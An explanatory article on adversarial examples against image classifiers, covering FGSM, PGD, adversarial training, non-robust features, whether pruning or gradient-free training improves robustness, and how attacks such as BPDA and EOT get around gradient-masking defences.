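# Pruning, gradient-free training and adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

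## Adversarial examples, attacks and pruning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, a photograph looks the same to a person before and after the change, but a neural network gives the two versions different labels. Researchers demonstrated the effect on linear spam filters as early as 2004, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name and reported finding such a change for every image tried, in every network studied.

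Many defences followed, but most did not last. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon found most of the defences' evaluations to be wrong or incomplete. Two possible defences concern the network itself. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, might make it harder to fool. Gradient-free training, which sets a network's weights by search or selection, might remove the information that attackers exploit.

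### Classifiers and their two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The symbol θ stands for all the weights. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading labels tie, and an attacker tries to push an input across it.

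Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y) to measure error. The loss is large when the network with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of the input x. It depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a derivative with respect to each.

| | Training gradient | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ∂L/∂θ | ∂L/∂x |
| Contents | one number per weight | one number per pixel |
| Meaning | how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, for a fixed input | how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, for fixed weights |
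| Usual purpose | the developer lowers the loss | the attacker raises the loss |

Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the loss through the layers, computes either of them cheaply.

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has larger photographs in a thousand classes and is the hardest of the three.

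### Norms and budgets

A norm measures how much an attacker changes an image, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed under that norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

L2 and L∞ budgets allow quite different changes to an image. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has a size of 1 in both L2 and L∞. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an L∞ size of only 0.3, but an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An L∞ budget of 0.3 therefore allows a faint change to every pixel but not the single flipped pixel, while an L2 budget of 1 does the reverse.

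An L∞ budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST. The usual budgets are 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The denominator is 255 because image files store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means a shift of at most eight levels.

With a fixed budget, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. Without one, the attacker can look for the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues did this with a general-purpose optimiser, measuring size in the L2 norm. Their MNIST results show that such changes affect a network very differently from random noise. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while the classifier still got 51% of digits right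 under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made them hardly readable.

Researchers limit attackers with norm budgets because they are convenient. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a detector doesn't care about the L∞ norm, and Carlini and colleagues call this approach "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although a model that withstands small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

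### The fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why a barely visible change can have a large effect. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can shift every input by ε. If each shift has the same sign as the corresponding weight, all the effects add up, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.7. This gap widens as the number of pixels grows, even though each pixel still changes by the same amount.

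The same reasoning yields an attack on a real network if one treats the loss as a straight slope around the input. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The attacker computes the input gradient once, at the original image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplying by ε then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, however weakly it influences the loss.

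For a linear two-class model, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly the worst change in the L∞ box. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, reports that such a model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% with ε = 0.25. A multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. In the paper's best-known illustration, a network labelled an ImageNet photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change of 0.007 per pixel, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

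FGSM's success does not prove the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into regions and the function is exactly linear inside each. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should tend to share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions. It also found that the line from the image in the FGSM direction crossed more region borders than a line in a random direction. The loss therefore bends more along the attack direction than the linear explanation implies, and a single straight step is a crude way to increase it.

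### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many small steps and look at the slope again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xₜ) )

The attacker starts from the original image or, more often, from a random point within the budget around it. In each round, the attacker computes the input gradient at the current point xₜ and moves the image by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings the result back inside the budget. For L∞, it clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used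 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (in units of 1/255) during training, and 20 steps for the hardest test.

PGD could stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a much higher one nearby. To see how often that happens, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for any one image were nearly equal, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on the input gradient will do much better than PGD. The networks they tested had informative gradients, so the conjecture may not hold for a network whose input gradient is zero or points the wrong way.

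### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD use backpropagation, so the attacker needs the network's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, and must either query the model repeatedly or make a transfer attack, which means creating adversarial examples on another network and trying them on the target. NIST also includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access, and calls the many cases of partial knowledge "gray-box".

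Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do in practice, but researchers judge defences mainly by white-box tests. Carlini and colleagues justify this with the old cryptographic rule that a defence should hold even when the adversary knows how it works, because designs leak.

An attack may fail because the attacker's gradient is missing or misleading, which is called gradient masking, or because no harmful change exists within the budget. The network is robust only in the second case.

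### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Because an attack may miss some adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a stronger attack may lower it.

The most widely studied way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples generated along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images and FGSM images equal weight in the training loss, and errors on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as a problem with two levels:

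minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the developer solves the outer minimization. In practice, for each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, computes the training gradient at the altered images, and updates the weights. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The attack used in training also has to be strong. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

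Their CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with PGD and tested at 8/255, shows how far robust accuracy depends on the attack:

| Attack | Network on which the attacker computed the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separate copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
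| PGD, 7 steps | a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Anyone who had run only the test in the last row would have thought the network almost immune.

These results are from 2017. The standard test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared in July 2026, the most robust kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 93.6% on clean images. The best model without a defence reaches 99.5% on clean images, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on them. The tests have changed little. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) again uses FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, with 8/255 as the default budget.

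Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget as much as on the attack. For PGD-based adversarial training of a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Perfect accuracy is not a sensible target, because some changes within the budget evidently spoil the image itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the altered images that its best network misclassified, and they misclassified many of them too.

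### Pruning

Pruning removes weights from a network, normally to save memory and computing time. The idea goes back to the late 1980s. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, explains that pruning works because a network needs many of its weights while it learns but can do without them afterwards. The survey describes pruning as the choice of a mask m, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying the weights θ by m entry by entry deletes the weights matched with zeros. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. The ideal mask gives the lowest loss at the chosen sparsity, but there are too many possible masks to try them all, so every practical method approximates this choice.

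The most common shortcut is to delete the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. More elaborate methods give each weight an importance score learned from data. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that an image network slides across the picture to detect a pattern. Removing filters leaves a smaller ordinary network, whereas removing individual weights leaves a network of the same shape with zeros in place of the removed weights.

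In the classic procedure, the developer trains the full network, prunes it, and then fine-tunes it by training the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy. The developer can prune and fine-tune once or over several rounds, such as three that each remove 30% of the original weights. Piras and colleagues report that comparisons found negligible differences between the two approaches. Other methods prune during training, or choose a sparse network at the outset and train only that. RST, one of the methods in the survey, chooses its mask before any training and does no training afterwards, so the network's behaviour comes entirely from which weights the mask keeps.

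It is hard to predict whether pruning should affect adversarial examples. In the linear model above, an attacker can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Pruning lowers that sum, but deleting the smallest weights lowers it least, and the legitimate signal passes through the same weights. There is also evidence that robustness needs a bigger network. A simple boundary may separate a set of points but still cut through the boxes of permitted changes around them, and avoiding every box takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

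The first question is whether removing parts of a network makes it harder to fool, and whether it matters which parts are removed. The second is about networks trained without ∂L/∂θ, for example by making many randomly altered copies and keeping those that classify best. Does such training leave the attacker without a usable ∂L/∂x, and if so, does the network also have fewer adversarial examples?

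## The argument that gradient-free training protects a network

FGSM and PGD both follow the input gradient, so a network without a usable input gradient would stop them. Gradient-free training seems to offer such a network. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Strong attacks find adversarial examples by following the input gradient.
2. A network trained without gradients has no usable input gradient.
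3. Without a usable input gradient, an attacker cannot find adversarial examples.
4. A network trained without gradients is therefore robust.

Step 1 is a fair description of most research. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini goes further and says there is "basically exactly one way" to generate adversarial examples, namely gradient descent. That is a simplification, because some attackers need only a model's outputs. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post on early research, describes an attack on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attackers trained a substitute network on the target's answers and followed the substitute's gradient, so step 3 is already in doubt.

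Step 2 draws on a real connection between training and attack. In the LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis (2024) calls gradients "a double-edged sword". Neural networks are differentiable, so a small change in any weight or pixel produces a small, calculable change in the loss. Developers can therefore use the gradient with respect to the weights to train a network, and attackers can use the gradient with respect to the input to fool it.

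Gradient-free training changes how a network's weights are chosen, but it doesn't remove differentiability, which is a property of the finished network. Davis does not recommend gradient-free training, though a reader could easily arrive at the idea. If differentiability makes networks both trainable and attackable, a developer who gives up its convenience in training might hope to take it from the attacker too.

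### A network with two weights

A very small classifier shows the difference. It has two inputs and two weights, and computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The classifier answers "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. The developer trains it by random search, without computing any derivatives. The developer draws many pairs of weights at random, counts how many training examples each pair classifies correctly, and keeps the best pair. Suppose that pair is w = (2, −1.5).

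Now take the input x = (0.5, 0.4), which belongs to class A. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the classifier gets it right. The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.15. A common loss for an example of class A is L = log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which has these two derivatives:

∂L/∂w = −p·x  and  ∂L/∂x = −p·w,  where p = 1/(1 + eˢ)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class, about 0.40. The input gradient is therefore about (−0.80, 0.60). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers the first input by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15. The new input, (0.35, 0.55), has a score of 0.70 − 0.825 = −0.125, so the classifier now outputs "class B".

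The attacker needed to know w, but not how the developer found it. If gradient descent had found the same two weights, the network would have had the same adversarial example. Step 2 is therefore false for this classifier, and the same reasoning applies to larger networks made of ordinary differentiable layers.

Some other networks do lack a useful gradient. Suppose the classifier outputs only the sign of its score, +1 or −1. The output is flat on either side of the decision boundary, so its derivative is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it does not exist. FGSM adds ε · sign(0) = 0 to each input and returns the original. But the classifier still assigns (0.35, 0.55) to class B. An attacker who knows the weights can ignore the sign function and differentiate the score, which is the simplest of several ways to get around a zero gradient.

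People associate zero gradients with gradient-free training because of units that only switch between two values. Ordinary backpropagation cannot train through such a unit, because its derivative is zero. Random search can, so a developer who wants on/off units may well choose it. The on/off units are still what removes the input gradient. A developer could train the two weights by gradient descent, add the sign function afterwards, and get the same flat output.

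### Missing gradients, misleading gradients and real robustness

The input gradient can also exist and point the wrong way. Add a small ripple to the score of the two-weight classifier:

s′ = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.02 · sin(200(x₁ − 0.5))

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.02, but it is very steep. At x₁ = 0.5 it adds −0.02 × 200 = −4 to the slope in the first input, which changes from +2 to −2. FGSM now raises the first input when it should lower it.

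The table compares four cases, all starting from the input (0.5, 0.4) with its score of 0.4.

| Classifier output | Budget ε | Gradient of the output | Input that FGSM returns | Does FGSM flip the class? | Is there an adversarial example within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.15 | (2, −1.5) | (0.35, 0.55) | yes | yes |
| Sign of the score | 0.15 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | no | yes |
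| Score with ripple | 0.15 | (−2, −1.5) | (0.65, 0.55) | no | yes |
| Plain score | 0.10 | (2, −1.5) | (0.4, 0.5) | no | no |

FGSM fails in each of the last three rows, so its success rate alone cannot distinguish them. The classifier is robust only in the bottom row, where the worst possible change lowers the score by 0.10 × (2 + 1.5) = 0.35. That leaves a score of 0.05, so no change within the budget can flip the class.

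The sign function and the ripple both mask the gradient, the first by removing it and the second by making it misleading. The four-step argument concludes from a missing gradient that no adversarial example lies nearby, but this doesn't follow. With two weights, a line of arithmetic is enough to check whether there is one. The same calculation is usually infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so researchers have to judge robustness from the attacks that failed.

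### The stronger argument

A better argument for gradient-free training, which doesn't depend on the attacker's gradient, is that it might find less fragile weights. Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and some are less fragile than others. Perhaps gradient descent tends to find the fragile ones.

In the two-weight classifier with w = (2, −1.5), an attacker can flip the class of (0.5, 0.4) with any budget above 0.4/3.5 ≈ 0.11. With w = (2, 0), the same input scores 1.0 and the attacker needs a budget above 0.5. If both pairs of weights classified all the training data correctly, the classifier's vulnerability would depend a good deal on which pair the training method produced.

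Researchers call such a preference the implicit bias of a training method, and some theory suggests that gradient descent's bias is bad for robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in networks with two layers of weights. It proves that gradient flow favours fragile solutions even where robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data that fall into clusters. Gradient flow converges to a network that small changes to the input can fool, even though the clusters are far enough apart for a boundary to lie safely between them.

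These proofs cover small networks under restrictive conditions. For example, the 2022 proof assumes that there are few training examples compared with the number of inputs, and that the examples overlap little. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), it is still unclear why gradient methods so often learn fragile networks in practice. More importantly, a proof that gradient flow converges to a fragile solution does not show that random search finds a robust one. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* leaves open whether other optimisation methods have a better bias.

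### Fragile features in the data

The main objection to the stronger argument is that the fragility may come from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. For example, if photographs of cats were on average very slightly brighter in some fine pattern of pixels than photographs of dogs, no person would notice, but a classifier could use the difference to tell them apart. An attacker could then reverse that difference with a tiny change to the image.

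Their definitions make this precise for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

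A useful feature that fails the robust test is what they call a non-robust feature, or, more plainly, a fragile one.

To show that such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a photograph that still looks exactly like a bird might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

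In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every bird became a "cat", every cat a "deer", and so on. They repeated both versions on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, using an L2 budget of 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary test images, nine-class ImageNet |
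|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more striking, despite its lower numbers. A network that had learned what birds look like to people would have called them cats, and would have got almost every ordinary test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned from the tiny changes that PGD had made. Those changes evidently contained information about real cats that carried over to unaltered photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect holds up, though it was weaker in the next-class version.

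Fragile features weaken the argument that gradient-free training protects a network. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and a fragile feature lowers it as much as a robust one if both predict the label equally well. Random search that keeps the most accurate candidates doesn't favor robust features either, since a candidate that exploits fragile ones scores higher and is kept. The features are in the images regardless of the training method, so any sufficiently accurate learner may pick them up.

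Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the data matter when the training method stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 image, they adjusted a different, randomly chosen image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. The adjusted image should then contain the features that the network used and few others. They trained a new network on the adjusted images with ordinary gradient-based training and no adversarial examples.

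| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on filtered images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Gradient descent produced a network with no robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.5 from one set of images and a partly robust network from another, so it cannot be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) drew the same conclusion about every other standard ingredient of training they had used in a later exchange with their critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*.

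Fragile features would also explain why transfer attacks work, since two networks that learn from the same kind of images tend to pick up the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples. If a gradient-free network learned the same fragile features, an attacker could make adversarial examples on an ordinary network and use them on the gradient-free one without needing its gradient.

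### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Several researchers tested whether the new networks had learned from fragile features. PGD might also have strengthened robust features slightly, in a way that a network can detect but people can't. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) checked this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 sets, using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so robust features account for part of that result. In the next-class version it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly explain most of the new network's accuracy in that version.

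Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that the surprising result does not require adversarial changes. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. He then trained a new network only on these images, unaltered and labeled with the first network's wrong answers. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

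The original team accepted the description but not the objection, because a copy can only do well on real images if what it copies is useful on real images, which was their original claim. They could also point to an experiment in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) in which copying failed. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but pushed a freshly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran ran the next-class experiment with them, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary test images right, against 23.7% with PGD. The labels came from a trained network in both cases, but the new network learned nothing useful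 about real images from these examples.

Nakkiran's result also revives part of the stronger argument. Some adversarial examples exploit defects of a single network, which he calls bugs, and a different training method might produce fewer of them. His toy problem is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A standard network that Nakkiran trained until it fitted 99.9% of the examples, wrong labels included, failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. When he stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The images contain no fragile features, so the vulnerability came from training for too long.

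Crawford and colleagues estimated how many adversarial examples are bugs of this kind by testing each successful example on four other networks trained in the same way from different starting weights. If the other networks barely responded, the example probably exploited a bug in the original network. If an example counts as a bug when the others responded less than a tenth as strongly as they would to a real change of class, then 39.6% of successful examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at the usual 8/255.

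They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. It still uses gradients, but it leads to a different function, as the stronger argument requires. The share of bugs at 3/255 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The smallest change that could manipulate the features the network relied on stayed at 0.013 in the L∞ norm, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation had 0.6% robust accuracy. A gradient-free method that removed only bugs would probably do no better at that perturbation size.

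Some learners might ignore fragile features altogether. Engstrom and colleagues explicitly do not claim that every model will learn them, since some features may be learnable only by certain network designs. Every network in their relabelling experiments was trained with gradients, so the results show that fragile features can be learned, but not that random search would find them. A weak search might miss faint patterns, but it might also produce a much less accurate network.

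Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that networks trained without labels make much less use of fragile features. They compared ordinary training on labels with three kinds of label-free training, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise from it. They trained a network in one of these ways on images that contained only fragile features, fitted a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.307 for fragile features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the networks had the same design.

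This weakens the step from "useful for classification" to "useful for any learner". But it gives little support to the argument for gradient-free training, because all four kinds of training used gradients and differed in their task. A random search that selects networks for their accuracy on labelled images has the same task as ordinary training, so this evidence suggests it would reward the same features.

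### The same two arguments for pruning

The argument for pruning also has two versions. In the weaker one, pruning hides the gradient an attacker needs. An attacker who has a copy of the full network but doesn't know which weights the developer removed will compute the gradient of the wrong network. That may make an attack less effective, but the pruned network may still have adversarial examples of its own. Pruning also doesn't normally remove the input gradient. If the developer deletes the smaller weight of the two-weight classifier, w becomes (2, 0), and the gradient of the score is (2, 0), which an attacker with white-box access can use as before.

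In the stronger version of the argument, pruning removes the weakness itself. In this example it does so for the input (0.5, 0.4), whose class becomes much harder to flip. But the pruned weight also helped classify other inputs correctly. Suppose the input (0.3, 0.6) belongs to class B. Before pruning, it scored −0.3 and the classifier correctly put it in class B. After pruning, it scores 0.6 and the classifier puts it in class A without any attack.

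The same problem arises in real networks if fragile features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues found. Pruning would make a network more robust if it removed only the weights that carry fragile features. Deleting the weights closest to zero is not designed to do that, and a developer who checks only clean accuracy has a reason to keep fragile features, because they raise it. The filtered images give some idea of what removing these features might achieve, although the filtering changed the data and not the network. A network trained on them was partly robust, but its clean accuracy was about ten points lower, and the filtering required an adversarially trained network.

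Even that improvement was fragile under a different norm. A network that Crawford and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on their own filtered version of CIFAR-10 kept 42.2% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. Their analysis suggests that the network had learned fragile features again, because the robust features in the filtered images are partly made up of fragile ones. Fine-tuning a pruned network on ordinary images carries a greater risk of relearning fragile features, since those images still contain all the ones that pruning was supposed to remove.

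## Gradient masking and why it fails as a defence

The argument for gradient-free training depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot find adversarial examples without a usable input gradient, and the weaker argument for pruning depends on much the same assumption. A long series of defences left attackers with a missing or misleading gradient, but attackers got around most of them, usually by computing a slightly different gradient.

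Papernot and colleagues (2017), who also attacked the MetaMind, Amazon and Google classifiers, used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and they already knew that such defences were incomplete. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how common the problem was and published a way around each of its main causes. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that follows from the design of the defence. A network can also learn a misleading gradient unintentionally during training.

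### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, either because the model contains a step that isn't differentiable or because numerical errors spoil the calculation. The sign function in the two-weight classifier shatters the gradient. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, also does this by replacing each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

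A stochastic gradient changes from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness when it classifies. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that takes an image 299 pixels wide, enlarges it to a random size of up to 330 pixels, and places it at a random position in a blank frame 331 pixels wide. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets one that is correct for a single size and position, but the next run will use another.

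Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per step, so if each factor is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size. If each is 1.1, they enlarge it almost 14,000 times. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, has this problem. Before classifying an image, it uses a generative model to change the image, pixel by pixel, into a more probable one nearby. This amounts to running many networks in sequence.

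### A surrogate gradient on the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues deal with shattered gradients by a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. BPDA leaves the forward run through the network alone and changes only the backward pass, which computes the derivatives:

1. The attacker runs the real, defended network on the current image.
2. On the way back, the attacker skips the derivative of the troublesome layer and uses the derivative of a smooth function with similar outputs.
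3. The attacker takes a PGD step with this surrogate gradient and starts again.

Take the classifier with w = (2, −1.5) that outputs only the sign of its score, and the input (0.5, 0.4). The score s is 0.4, so the output o is +1. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂o · ∂o/∂s · ∂s/∂x

With L = log(1 + e⁻ᵒ), ∂L/∂o is −1/(1 + e), or about −0.27, and ∂s/∂x is just w. But ∂o/∂s, the derivative of the sign function, is zero, which makes the whole product zero. The attacker replaces it with 1, as if the layer passed its input on unchanged, and gets

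−0.27 × 1 × (2, −1.5) ≈ (−0.54, 0.40)

The plain score gave the gradient (−0.80, 0.60), which has the same signs, so FGSM with ε = 0.15 again returns (0.35, 0.55). The sign-output classifier assigns this input to class B. BPDA also works when the derivative exists but is misleading. For the score with a ripple, the attacker can use the slope of the plain score on the backward pass and reach the same adversarial input.

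Many defences process the image, for example with JPEG compression, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The processed image looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the processed image and use it as the gradient at the original. To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a gradual ramp.

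Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) has to keep the real defence in the forward pass and use a smooth substitute only in the backward pass. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that when the substitute was used in both directions, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely. Each surrogate gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

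### Averaging over the randomness

For randomised defences, the attacker looks for a change that works on average over the random choices. This method is called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, and it relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

Here t is the random transformation and f is the classifier. At each step, the attacker runs the defence several times on the same image, averages the gradients and shifts the image in the resulting direction.

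Suppose a pixel's true average gradient is 0.1, but the defence's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient in each run. The gradient from a single run has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the noise to a tenth, and the average has the right sign 84% of the time. Over tens of thousands of pixels and many steps, that accuracy is enough for a strong attack.

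Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% with EOT, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

### Searching in a different space

Reparameterisation lets an attacker avoid differentiating through a long computation. Suppose the defence uses a long search to turn x into g(x), then classifies the result. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then optimise over z by differentiating through h instead of g.

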